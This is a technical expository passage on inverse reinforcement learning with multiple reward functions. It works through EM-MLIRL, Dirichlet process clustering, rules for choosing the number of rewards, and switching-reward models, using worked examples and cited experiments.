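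Expectation-maximization (EM) can get stuck at the single-reward solution. If both rewards in the example start by giving left a probability of 0.5, every posterior weight is 0.5, both M-steps use the same weighted data, and neither reward changes. Random starting weights avoid this exact tie, but a near tie still slows learning. If the two probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49, the first reward's probability of left reaches only 0.61 after five rounds.

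Long demonstrations create a different problem. If one reward fits a 400-step demonstration better by an average of only 0.05 in log-probability per step, the odds in its favour are e²⁰, or almost 500 million to one. The E-step then assigns nearly every demonstration entirely to one reward or another in the first round, when the weights are still random. Later rounds may never correct a bad assignment, because each reward has by then been fitted to the demonstrations assigned to it.

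Small groups make this worse. If the few demonstrations assigned to a reward all make the same choice in some situation, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, as it did for the walker who went around a puddle once. A demonstration with the opposite choice then has almost no chance of being assigned to the group. A penalty on large weights helps, and Dempster and colleagues show that EM works the same way with such a penalty if it comes from a prior. Many random starts are the usual precaution against all these problems, as they are for MLIRL alone.

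### Two walkers and some puddles

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested EM-MLIRL on a 5 × 5 puddle grid like the one in their single-path example. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and the other ignored them. The data consisted of 12 unlabelled demonstrations, five from the first expert and seven from the second. The researchers used the same three features and added the negation of each. (With MLIRL, which allows negative weights, the negations don't make any new preferences possible. They matter for methods such as MWAL, which restricts weights to be non-negative.)

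The researchers set K to 5 to give the clustering some flexibility and ran ten rounds. The five learned rewards produced only two distinct policies and three copies. EM assigned clear demonstrations to the right expert and divided the weight of ambiguous ones, which is correct when a path fits both experts. After the first round, for example, it gave one of the second expert's paths a probability of 0.3 of having come from the first.

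The copies did little harm to the predictions, because two identical rewards with shares of 0.2 and 0.3 predict the same behaviour as one with a share of 0.5. But because of the copies, the researchers had to identify the two experts by hand, and they knew beforehand that there were two. The experiment shows that EM-MLIRL can separate experts who differ strongly and consistently using very few demonstrations, but not how often it would succeed with other sets of paths or less distinct experts.

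### Acting on a new demonstration

The learned rewards can also help an apprentice that sees one new demonstration and has to act for the person who gave it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues treat the original data as background knowledge. The apprentice applies the E-step formula to the new demonstration, which gives a probability pₖ for each learned reward rₖ, and then finds the best policy for the weighted average

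r̄(s,a) = Σₖ pₖ rₖ(s,a).

To see why this is the right reward to plan with, let f(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The value of the policy under reward rₖ is Σ f(s,a) rₖ(s,a), summed over states and actions. Its expected value, given the apprentice's uncertainty about k, is

Σₖ pₖ Σ f(s,a) rₖ(s,a) = Σ f(s,a) r̄(s,a).

The policy with the highest value under the average reward function also has the highest expected value when the true reward function is uncertain. If the reward functions are linear in the features, the apprentice only has to average their weights and plan once.

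The derivation assumes the probabilities stay fixed while the apprentice acts. Suppose the apprentice can deliver one of three things, and the person has one of two goals.

| Choice | Reward under goal 1 | Reward under goal 2 | Average at 50:50 | Average at 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At even odds the apprentice delivers C, although nobody with either goal would choose it. C is still the best choice if the apprentice must decide immediately. If it could find out the goal first, it would get a reward of 10 every time, so asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the reward by less than 4. Planning for the average reward never accounts for this, because the average doesn't include the benefit of learning more. Once the first goal's probability rises above 0.6, the apprentice switches to A.

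Averaging also depends on the scale of each reward. If the rewards for goal 1 were twice as large, A would average 10 and C would average 9, so at even odds the apprentice would choose A. MLIRL infers larger rewards from more consistent demonstrators, which gives them more influence over the compromise. Averaging the r_h variants of a reward doesn't cause this problem, because the result is another such variant with the same best policy.

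The new person may also have a goal that was absent from the data. The researchers' motivating example is a surveillance system that classifies people as "normal" or "threatening" by their inferred intentions. The posterior weights always add up to 1, so they can strongly favor one group even when the person fits none of them. Someone who goes left in 60 of 100 choices matches neither of the two groups, yet the odds that this person belongs to the first group are 9²⁰ to 1. The likelihood can reveal the mismatch. Under the first reward, these choices have a log-likelihood of −98, compared with about −33 for a typical member of the group.

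### Four ways to drive

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the whole procedure in a simulated highway with three lanes and an off-road lane on each side. The car drives at a constant speed among other cars and can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The features were speed, collisions and off-road visits, again with their negations. One person acted out four driving styles:

- Safe avoids both collisions and going off-road.
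- Student avoids collisions but doesn't mind going off-road.
- Demolition hits every car but stays on the road.
- Nasty hits every car and doesn't mind going off-road.

In the 2011 version, the demonstrations lasted from ten seconds to two minutes, K was 6 and EM ran for ten rounds. The researchers tried each of their seven algorithms as the inner method. They then gave the learner a new drive in the Student style and measured how much reward its policy earned under Student's reward function. MLIRL and maximum entropy IRL worked best. With either one, EM also beat two simpler approaches, one that learned only from the new drive and one that fitted a single reward to all the drives, old and new.

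Vroman's thesis repeats the experiment with 12 demonstrations of 60 steps, three in each style. This time K was 5, EM ran for five rounds, and the causal version of maximum entropy IRL replaced the original. The table gives the EVD for Student over ten runs.

| Method | Mean EVD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EM with MLIRL | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| EM with maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.44 | 0.01 |
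| EM with LPAL | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| One reward for all the data | 1.45 | – |
| EM with projection | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| EM with policy gradient | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| EM with LPIRL | 1.78 | 0 |
| EM with MWAL | 1.78 | 0.01 |

EM with MLIRL lost less than a quarter as much value as the single reward did. The single reward's poor result is unsurprising, since half the demonstrations avoided other cars and the other half aimed for them.

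But splitting the data was not enough by itself. Four of the seven EM variants did worse than the single reward, and LPAL did only slightly better. The two clear successes were the methods that maximise a likelihood, probably because the E-step needs each reward to make its own group's demonstrations more likely than the other groups'. A method with a different objective may return rewards that give almost random Boltzmann policies. Every demonstration is then about equally likely under every reward, and the groups never separate. The results for LPIRL and MWAL hardly varied between runs, which would fit this explanation, though the thesis doesn't report the groups that each method found. The table also has only one single-reward result, so we can't tell from it whether splitting hurt MWAL or whether MWAL would have done just as badly on the pooled data.

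Both versions of the experiment evaluated only the Student style. A method could score well by learning to avoid collisions, a preference that fits the Safe style almost as well, without separating Demolition from Nasty. Separate EVDs for all four styles would have shown whether EM recovered all four preferences or only the one tested. The small standard deviation for MLIRL suggests that its results don't depend much on the random starts, but it is little evidence of how they would change with a different set of 12 drives.

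### Students who choose how to learn

In these experiments, the researchers already knew the demonstrators' aims. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied EM-MLIRL to 127 real students whose aims nobody had recorded. The students spent about two hours each with a program that teaches probability, and completed around 400 steps. At each step they could solve the problem themselves or let the program show them the solution. The researchers compressed 142 measurements of a student's progress into 432 discrete states and estimated the transition probabilities from the logs.

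In the first tests, on simulated data with known strategies, the method correctly sorted every demonstration in a grid world and a highway simulation, and about 96% of demonstrations in a task where a car either climbs a hill on the right or parks in the valley. It misclassified some climbs as attempts to park because the car must first roll left to build up momentum.

For the students, the researchers tried increasing values of K until a stopping rule ended the search at three groups.

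| Group | Students | Hours of training | Steps solved by the student | Mean learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Learning-oriented" | 50 | 2.52 | 87.5% | 23.4 |
| "Efficient-oriented" | 64 | 2.18 | 84.9% | −4.4 |
| "No learning" | 13 | 2.10 | 77.1% | −98.4 |

The model's groups differed significantly in learning gain, although the model had no access to the students' final test scores. This is some evidence that the groups reflect a real difference in how the students worked. Sorting the students by how closely they followed a single fitted policy produced groups that differed in training time but not significantly in learning gain.

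The evidence for the third group, "no learning", is weak, however. The learning gain divides a student's improvement by the room left for improvement, so a student who falls from 98 points to 90 has a gain of −400%. This group had the highest average score before the training, and its gains had a standard deviation of 340, so a few such students could account for much of its average gain. Yang and colleagues also chose the group names after looking at times and test results, so a name like "efficient-oriented" reflects their interpretation of those results, not the learned reward weights.

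They also report a log-likelihood of about −6,400 for EM-MLIRL, compared with −8,800 for the best of three standard clustering methods. EM-MLIRL chooses its groups to make the likelihood high, so its advantage on the same data is expected, and predictions for new data are a better test.

Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, reports such a test using the same EM scheme with a different inner method, which handles the 142 measurements without compressing them. The student part had appeared earlier in *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The data came from 53 students with good test results, who chose between solving a problem alone, solving it with the program and studying a worked example. On held-out students, the mixture predicted 79.5%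 of choices correctly, against 73.7% for the same inner method with a single reward. When Islam trained on 24 students from one year and tested on 29 from the next, the figures were 74.5% and 66.9%.

These gains are more convincing than a better fit to the training data, but their size depends on how the model assigned the new students to groups. If it used their complete records, the assignments were based partly on the same choices it was supposed to predict. A stricter test would use only the first part of a session to assign each student to a group, then predict the rest.

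Islam also tried the method on hospital records of treatment to prevent septic shock. In one of the three data sets, the mixture did better than the single reward on every measure, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.634 to 0.778. In the other two, it did better on some measures and worse on others. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) uses the same EM scheme with neural-network rewards to sort a radar's recorded behaviour by task. Such a radar switches rapidly between tasks, so the method relies on each recorded trajectory belonging to only one of them.

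## How many reward functions should be fitted?

The user chooses K, the number of reward functions, before running EM-MLIRL. The lowest choice, K = 1, gives all the demonstrations the same reward function, and the highest gives each demonstration its own.

If K is too low, the learned rewards are biased. In the evenly split left-or-right example, the single fitted reward valued both options equally, and more data would not have corrected this. Fitting each demonstration separately removes this bias but leaves very little data for each reward. Suppose a demonstrator goes left with probability 0.9, so the true gap between the two action values is 2.2. An estimate of that gap from one demonstration of ten choices has a standard error of about 1.05, compared with 0.15 from 50 such demonstrations. There is also a 35% chance that all ten choices are left, in which case no finite gap maximises the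 likelihood.

An analyst could fit a separate reward to each demonstration and then cluster the rewards. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, object that one demonstration may hold too little data for a reliable reward, and that there may be too few rewards to cluster. The ambiguity of rewards makes this worse, because two demonstrations by the same person can produce very different weights that imply the same behaviour.

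### Separate rewards with a shared prior

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) assume that each demonstration has its own reward function, but that all the reward functions come from a common distribution, which they also estimate. Each demonstration therefore provides evidence about which rewards are plausible for the others, which helps most when a demonstration is short.

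Suppose the common distribution is a bell curve. In the left-or-right example, it would have a mean gap of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.2. An estimated gap of 2.2 from ten choices would then shrink by about a fifth, to 1.8. This reduces the average error, although a bell curve describes two opposed groups badly because it peaks at a gap of 0, which nobody has.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a different distribution, in which the states' rewards are positive and add up to 1. Their simplest algorithm draws many candidates for the common distribution. From each candidate, it draws a reward function and a β for every demonstration. It then weights the candidates by how probable they make the recorded actions.

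The researchers tested the approach on randomly generated decision processes, with one 50-step demonstration per task. The advantage of the shared prior grew with the number of tasks, while a model with a single reward for all the tasks slowly got worse. The test suited the method because they drew the true rewards from the same kind of layered distribution that the method assumes. The method doesn't identify which demonstrations share a reward function.

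### A model that can open new clusters

Choi and Kim use a Dirichlet process as the shared prior. It gives a positive probability to two demonstrations having exactly the same reward function, so the demonstrations fall into clusters. The number of clusters isn't fixed in advance. As in EM-MLIRL, the reward function stays the same throughout each demonstration.

Take one of M demonstrations and suppose the clusters of the others are known. Before looking at its actions, the model gives these probabilities:

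P(join cluster k) = nₖ / (M − 1 + α)

P(open a new cluster) = α / (M − 1 + α)

Here nₖ is the number of other demonstrations in cluster k, and α is a positive number that the analyst chooses. With 11 other demonstrations and α = 1, the chance that a demonstration starts a new cluster is 1/12. If the other 11 form clusters of eight and three, its chances of joining them are 8/12 and 3/12. The order of the demonstrations makes no difference, so the same rule applies to each.

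The analyst still influences the number of clusters through α. With α = 1, the rule alone produces an average of 3.1 clusters among 12 demonstrations, 5.2 among 100 and 7.5 among 1,000.

The rest of the model is Bayesian IRL, with action values that assume all later choices will be optimal. Choi and Kim explore the posterior with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, a random walk that proposes changes and accepts only some of them. Each round has four steps:

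1. For each demonstration ξ, propose a cluster using the rule above. If the cluster is new, draw its reward function from the prior.
2. Accept the move with probability min(1, P(ξ|r_new) / P(ξ|r_old)), where r_old and r_new are the rewards of the old and proposed clusters.
3. For each cluster, propose a changed reward r* = r + (τ²/2)∇log f(r) + τε. Here f(r) is the prior probability of r times the likelihood of the cluster's demonstrations, τ sets the step size, and ε is random noise.
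4. Accept r* with probability min(1, f(r*)g(r|r*) / (f(r)g(r*|r))), where g(x|y) is the probability density of proposing x from y.

The cluster sizes don't appear in step 2 because the proposal in step 1 already accounts for them. Suppose a demonstration with nine lefts and one right belongs to a cluster whose reward is indifferent between the two, so its probability under that reward is 0.00098. If the new reward drawn from the prior favours left with probability 0.9, the probability rises to 0.039 and the move is always accepted. If the new reward favours right just as strongly, the chance of acceptance is about one in a million.

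In step 3, the gradient pushes each reward towards values that fit better, and the noise lets the reward leave a local peak. Step 4 corrects for uphill proposals being more likely than downhill ones. The sampler never solves a complete IRL problem, whereas EM-MLIRL solves K of them in every round. The sampler produces a long series of clusterings, each with its rewards. The fraction of these clusterings that have three clusters, for example, estimates the posterior probability that there are three.

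The same rule handles a new demonstration, which may come from somebody with a new goal. For one sample of clusters and rewards, Choi and Kim approximate the expected reward as

r̄ = [αP(ξ|r̂)r̂ + Σ nₖP(ξ|rₖ)rₖ] / Z,

where r̂ is the best reward for the new demonstration alone and Z makes the weights add up to 1. They then average over the samples. EM-MLIRL forced the person who went left in 60 of 100 choices into an existing group. Here r̂ makes those choices about e³¹ times as likely as that group's reward does, so the new reward gets almost all the weight.

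The approximation favours new rewards somewhat too much because it uses the likelihood of the best fit, while an exact calculation would average the likelihood over the prior. For a sequence of ten choices with nine lefts, the best fit gives a likelihood of 0.039. If every probability of going left is equally plausible beforehand, the average is only 0.009.

### Why the correct K did worst

Choi and Kim first compared their Dirichlet process model with EM-MLIRL on an 8 × 8 grid, divided into 2 × 2 regions with one feature each. Moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. They generated 40-step demonstrations from three random reward functions and ran EM-MLIRL with K set to 3, 6 or 9. With few demonstrations, both methods did about as well as fitting each demonstration separately by Bayesian IRL. With more, both did better than separate fits, and the Dirichlet process model had a lower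 EVD and more accurate clusters than EM-MLIRL at any K. It also converged much faster.

The second test used a three-lane highway with three simulated drivers. Two liked to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third liked to drive slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three demonstrations of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten data sets.

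| Method | EVD | Clusters found | EVD for new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each demonstration | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM-MLIRL, K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.20 | 4.14 |
| EM-MLIRL, K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.30 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.10 | 0.30 |

EM-MLIRL did worst with the correct K, which was 3. It found only 2.20 clusters on average, so it often merged drivers with different preferences. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima. With K = 3, there are no spare reward functions, so if two start near the same driver's behaviour, the third has to cover both of the other drivers. Suppose each reward function starts near one of the three drivers, chosen uniformly at random. All three drivers then get a reward function in only 22% of runs with K = 3, but in 74% with K = 6. Actual EM runs are more complicated,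 but this simple model predicts an average of 2.1 drivers covered at K = 3, close to the 2.20 clusters found.

The result is therefore evidence about the search, and doesn't show that three was the wrong number of rewards. More random starts might have helped. In the table, grouping the demonstrations correctly improved only modestly on separate fits, from 0.52 to 0.35, while grouping them wrongly made the results much worse.

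Restarts didn't solve the problem in a third test, which used the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players with different styles supplied three demonstrations each. EM-MLIRL with K = 4 used only three clusters and mixed up several players, even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet process model put one demonstration with the wrong player. It also split the demonstrations of the player who liked killing enemies and avoided coins between two clusters, so it found five reward functions for four players. The rewards for those two clusters had the same signs for both preferences.

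Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, used maximum entropy IRL and got too few clusters in some runs and too many in another. Given 25 demonstrations each of aggressive and evasive driving in a grid, EM with K = 2 often put all 50 in one cluster. A version that could open new clusters started with many and reduced them to the correct two in fewer than 20 rounds. On data from a more realistic driving simulator, it ended with five clusters, of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The two large ones matched the two styles. Rajasekaran and colleagues explain the other three as demonstrations that were inconsistent with the rest because of how the simulated cars chose their paths. If so, the extra clusters kept odd demonstrations from distorting the main rewards but didn't represent additional driving styles.

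### A neural network with a growing set of rewards

Choi and Kim's rewards are linear in known features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines the same rule for opening clusters with a neural network. The shared part of the network, which has five hidden layers of 256 units, turns the description of a state into learned features. Each intention has its own linear reward function of those features. Opening a cluster adds one such function, and the program deletes functions that have no demonstrations assigned to them. All the demonstrations train the shared part, so a small cluster's own demonstrations only have to determine the weights on the features.

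Sampling every weight of a large network would be slow, so Bighashdel and colleagues use EM with random assignments. One version calculates the posterior probability of each existing intention and of one new intention, then draws an assignment from those probabilities. The other proposes an assignment from the prior and accepts or rejects it as Choi and Kim do. Each round of the second version is faster, but the first needs fewer rounds and takes less time overall.

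The researchers used Choi and Kim's 8 × 8 grid and two 32 × 32 grids with nonlinear rewards. The new methods had a lower EVD than EM-MLIRL and the original Dirichlet process model, especially on the larger grids. Much of that advantage could come from the neural network, because the older methods can't represent nonlinear rewards.

Comparing versions of the new method isolates the effect of K better. Bighashdel and colleagues varied the true number of reward functions from one to six, with 16 demonstrations for each, and compared versions that fixed K at 2 or 5 with versions that inferred it. Setting K too low or too high raised the EVD, while the versions that inferred K were less sensitive to the true number. However, the six rewards suited a shared network because they assigned the same three values (+5, 0 and −10) to the same three kinds of cell in different orders.

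Inferring K also required a suitable α. With three true rewards and 48 demonstrations, an α between 0.5 and 1 gave the best results. Lower values produced too few intentions and higher values too many. The prior mean number of clusters for 48 demonstrations is 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1, so the best settings were ones where the prior mean was already roughly right.

### Starting from a rough clustering

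If local maxima are the main problem, a better starting point may help more than a different model. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) add up the discounted features along each demonstration and group the totals with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together. They either fit a reward to each group or use the group's average feature totals as its reward weights. EM starts from these rewards instead of random ones.

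They tested this on a grid crossed by lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each of three types of agent lost 1 point for every cell of its preferred material and 10 for every cell of the others. They used 100 demonstrations for training and 100 for testing, and ran 100 versions of the experiment with maximum entropy IRL as the inner method. They evaluated the learned rewards with a generalised EVD, which pairs learned and true reward functions to give the lowest average loss.

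| Starting point | EM rounds | Time in seconds | Held-out negative log-likelihood | Generalised EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, fitted rewards | 3.4 | 33 | 19.65 | 3.70 |
| k-means, average features | 5.1 | 22 | 19.76 | 4.49 |
| Random | 17.2 | 137 | 20.05 | 6.75 |
| True labels, no EM | – | – | 19.65 | 3.65 |

Starting from fitted rewards did almost as well as knowing the true labels. Snoswell and colleagues also prove that the average-feature start is near-optimal if the groups are well separated, but by near-optimal they mean that the next round of EM barely changes the posterior weights, which can also happen at a poor local maximum.

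Two taxi drivers with identical preferences collect very different feature totals if one is going to the airport and the other around the corner, so separation in feature totals doesn't imply a difference in rewards. Snoswell and colleagues found that the groups were poorly separated in GPS data from taxis in Porto, where the road network has 292,604 segments. Training took longer when started from average features than from random starts, but starting from fitted rewards cut the training time from 198 to 68 minutes, with about the same held-out likelihood.

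Their method needs K in advance. For Porto, they clustered the feature totals with a method that infers the number of groups, and estimated K as about three. Nobody knows the true number of driving styles in that data, so the estimate can't be checked.

### Rules for choosing K

The most direct rule is to fit several values of K and keep the one that gives complete held-out demonstrations the highest likelihood. But held-out likelihood can differ little between good and poor fits. In LiMIIRL's grid results, random starts had a generalised EVD almost twice that of the best starts, but the held-out log-likelihoods differed by only 0.4, within the reported margins of error. Held-out likelihood can also keep rising with K, as it does with PRISM, a method for rewards that change during a demonstration. When several values of K do almost equally well, the smallest is the easiest to interpret and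 leaves the most data for each reward.

Information criteria avoid holding out data by charging for each parameter. With p parameters, N observations and a maximum log-likelihood of L, the two best-known criteria are

AIC = 2p − 2L

BIC = p log N − 2L,

and the analyst picks the K with the lowest value. K reward functions with d weights each have p = Kd + K − 1, including the group shares. In the left-or-right example with 20 demonstrations, a second reward adds two parameters. AIC charges 4 for them and BIC charges 6.0, while 2L rises by about 120, so both criteria clearly prefer two rewards to one.

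In harder cases, the answer depends on how the analyst counts observations and parameters. On Choi and Kim's highway, one more reward function adds six weights and a group share. BIC's penalty for these seven parameters is 15 if N is the nine demonstrations, but 41 if N is the 360 steps. Neither count is right for all seven, because the precision of the estimated shares depends on the number of demonstrations, while that of the weights depends on the number of steps. The six weights also have only four degrees of freedom. The car is always in exactly one of three lanes, so adding the same amount to all three lane weights doesn't change the predicted behavior, and the same is true of the two speed weights. Finally, a superfluous reward function invalidates the usual derivation of BIC, as it did the chi-squared threshold.

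The analyst can also test stability by refitting the model to random subsets of the demonstrations and checking how often the same pairs of demonstrations are grouped together. If a third reward function splits one group differently every time, the data probably don't support it. Stability can't be the only criterion, since K = 1 always produces the same grouping. The correct K can also look unstable if EM keeps stopping at different local maxima, as it may have done on the highway with K = 3.

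A practical precaution is to set K higher than the expected number of reward functions, use many starting points, and then merge reward functions that lead to the same policy, even if their weights differ. Extra reward functions did little harm in the puddle experiment and helped in the highway one.

### Extra clusters that more data does not remove

More demonstrations don't make a Dirichlet process model converge on the right number of reward functions. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) prove that if a fixed number of groups generated the data and α is fixed, the posterior probability of the correct number of clusters doesn't approach 1 as the amount of data grows. The theorem covers data with finitely many possible values, which includes demonstrations of a fixed length in a finite MDP.

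The prior rule explains why. If n demonstrations all come from one reward function and α = 1, the rule gives a probability of 1/n to a single cluster containing all of them, and almost the same probability, 1/(n − 1), to exactly one demonstration being alone and the rest being together.

The likelihood doesn't settle the matter either. Let P(ξ) be the probability of demonstration ξ under the true reward function, and m(ξ) its average probability over all the rewards in the prior. Moving ξ into its own cluster multiplies the likelihood by about m(ξ)/P(ξ) when n is large. For a typical demonstration this is less than 1, but for an unusual one it can be much more. If the true reward favours left with probability 0.9, a demonstration with six lefts and four rights is about eight times as likely in a cluster of its own, assuming that all probabilities of going left are equally plausible beforehand.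 The average of the ratio over demonstrations is

Σ P(ξ) × m(ξ)/P(ξ) = Σ m(ξ) = 1.

For large n, splitting off one demonstration is therefore about as probable as keeping them all together. The odds for splitting off two are about 1/2, for three about 1/3, and so on, and the sum of these odds grows without limit. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows the same effect with data from a single bell curve, where the posterior probability that there is just one cluster goes to 0.

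The extra clusters are usually tiny. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, proves that if K groups generated the data, the number of clusters grows with the logarithm of the sample size, but the share of observations outside the K largest clusters shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the groups' distributions differ only in location, so it doesn't directly apply to demonstrations, but it suggests paying more attention to cluster sizes than to the number of clusters. Many analysts already ignore very small clusters, though Miller and Harrison leave open whether this gives the right number as the sample grows.

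Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that estimating α instead of fixing it can let the model find the correct number of groups, provided the groups never produce overlapping observations. Boltzmann demonstrators don't meet this condition, because they give every action some probability, so any of them could produce any demonstration.

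Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of groups. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), a 1994 result by Nobile shows that such a model converges to the true number for continuous data, if no other mixture with as few groups would produce the same distribution. Short demonstrations can fail this requirement. Two left-or-right choices weren't enough to identify two groups, and identifying K groups takes at least 2K − 1 choices per demonstration, so ten choices can identify at most five groups.

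The guarantee also assumes that the model of each group is correct. Miller and Harrison expect modeling errors to severely affect the estimated number of groups, and with enough demonstrations, even a slight habit that the model omits can lead to an additional reward function. But if a city's drivers have an endless variety of aims, the number of clusters should grow with the sample, because a larger sample will include aims that a smaller one missed. A Dirichlet process is then a sensible model.

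## What if the reward function changes during a demonstration?

EM-MLIRL gives each demonstration a single hidden label, so it can't represent the driver who sets out for the store, remembers the meeting and turns round. Suppose a demonstrator goes left five times and then right five times. A reward that makes left 90% likely at each step gives this sequence a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ = 0.0000059, and so does one that makes right 90% likely. The E-step therefore splits the demonstration evenly between them. A reward that makes both directions equally likely gives the sequence a probability of 0.00098, about 165 times as much. If many demonstrators change direction partway through, the fitted rewards will move towards indifference between left and right, even though none of the demonstrators is indifferent.

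If the demonstrator switches between the two strong preferences with probability 0.1 at each step, the same sequence has a probability of 0.0097, ten times its probability under the indifferent reward.

If the reward could switch too freely, each action could have its own reward and the model could fit any demonstration perfectly, which would make the inferred rewards meaningless. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that with switching, the usual ambiguity of rewards can arise at every time step, and proposes to reduce it by preferring explanations with few switches. Most models in this area also limit switching, but they differ in what can cause a switch.

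### A hidden label for every step

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, give the example of a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Their model has K reward functions and a hidden label zₜ for each step t, which indicates the active one. The demonstrator arrives in state sₜ with the previous label j, changes to label k with probability τ(j,sₜ,k), and then draws an action from the Boltzmann policy πₖ. Leaving out the starting state and the transition probabilities, which don't depend on the rewards, the probability of a demonstration together with one particular sequence of labels is

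ρ(z₀) × Π τ(zₜ₋₁,sₜ,zₜ) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ), with k = zₜ and the product over steps t = 1 to T.

Here ρ gives the probabilities of the initial label.

The switching probabilities τ can be a table with separate entries for every state in the data. Alternatively, they can depend on features of the state through a logistic formula. With two reward functions, the probability that the next label is 1 is then

1 / (1 + exp(−ωⱼ·g(s))),

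where g(s) contains the features and ωⱼ the weights for the current label j. In one of the paper's grids, the features are a barrier and a constant, and the weights for label 1 are −11 and 12. At a barrier they add up to 1, so the demonstrator keeps label 1 with probability 0.731 and changes with probability 0.269. Elsewhere the sum is 12 and a change is almost impossible. The formula needs fewer parameters than the table and also gives probabilities for states that no demonstrator visited.

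The model plans each policy πₖ as if reward k would last forever, so it assumes the demonstrator never prepares for a change of reward. Nguyen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that demonstrators often learn what triggers the switch, such as a toll, only on arrival. The assumption suits a driver who suddenly remembers a meeting, but not one who expects a call from the office and so stays nearby.

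### Estimating the labels

The E-step has to average over all possible label sequences. With two reward functions and 500 steps there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ of them, so listing them is impossible. The forward–backward algorithm gets the same answer from two passes through the demonstration. The forward pass starts with f₀(k) = ρₖ and computes

fₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) Σⱼ fₜ₋₁(j) τ(j,sₜ,k),

which is the probability of the first t actions together with label k at step t. The backward pass starts with b(k) = 1 at the last step and computes

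bₜ(k) = Σⱼ τ(k,sₜ₊₁,j) πⱼ(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) bₜ₊₁(j),

the probability of the later actions given label k at step t. (Both again leave out the transition probabilities.) The posterior weight of reward k at step t is then

wₜ(k) = fₜ(k) bₜ(k) / Σⱼ fₜ(j) bₜ(j).

Each pass takes about K² calculations per step.

In the sequence of five lefts and five rights, the sixth choice is the first right. Given only the first six choices, the probability that the demonstrator still prefers left is 0.47, since one right could be a slip. The four rights that follow make a slip unlikely, and the backward pass lowers the probability to 0.10. At steps four to seven, the probabilities that the left-preferring reward is active are 0.99, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.01.

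### Refitting the rewards and the switches

As in EM-MLIRL, the M-step splits into separate problems. The new ρₖ is the average posterior weight of label k at the start of the demonstrations. Each reward function maximises

Σ wₜ(k) log πₖ(aₜ|sₜ), with the sum over all steps of all demonstrations.

This is MLIRL's log-likelihood with a weight for each step instead of each demonstration. The inner method is therefore the same, including the Boltzmann average and the need to plan before each gradient step.

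The switching probabilities come from expected counts. For each arrival in a state, the two passes also give the probability that the label was j before and k after:

fₜ₋₁(j) τ(j,sₜ,k) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) bₜ(k) / Σᵢ fₜ(i) bₜ(i).

If τ is a table, the new τ(j,s,k) is the expected number of changes from label j to label k in state s, divided by the expected number of arrivals in s with label j. With the logistic formula, gradient ascent finds the weights ω. The procedure can stop at a local maximum, so Nguyen and colleagues run it from 20 random starting guesses and keep the best result.

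After fitting, an analyst often wants a single division of the demonstration into segments. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable complete sequence of labels by replacing the forward pass's sum over previous labels with a maximum, recording which label gave the maximum at each step, and tracing these labels back from the end. It assigns the first five of the ten choices to one reward and the last five to the other. This sequence has 77% of the total probability, so the exact moment of the change is still somewhat uncertain.

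### EM-MLIRL as the case without switching

Setting τ(k,s,k) = 1 for every label and state makes switching impossible. The forward pass then multiplies ρₖ by the probability of each action under reward k, so its value at the last step is ρₖP(ξ|θₖ). Dividing this by the sum over all reward functions gives the posterior weight from EM-MLIRL's E-step. Every step of the demonstration has that same weight, so the reward updates also match EM-MLIRL's. Nguyen and colleagues use this restricted version as their baseline, so their comparisons isolate the effect of switching.

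### Grids and taxis

The first test used a 5 × 5 grid of land and water. The simulated demonstrator preferred either land or water on the way to a destination, and could change preference on only two squares, with a probability of 0.5 in one direction and 0.7 in the other. As the number of demonstrations grew, the switching model's log-likelihood got close to that of the true model, while EM-MLIRL's stayed well below it.

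The second grid had the barriers described above, where the demonstrator might give up on the destination and head back to the start. Nguyen and colleagues removed every demonstration that visited one particular barrier square. The model's switching probabilities at that square were still very close to the true ones, because the logistic formula carried over what it had learned at the other barriers. Both tests used the correct number of rewards and the correct kind of switching, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold.

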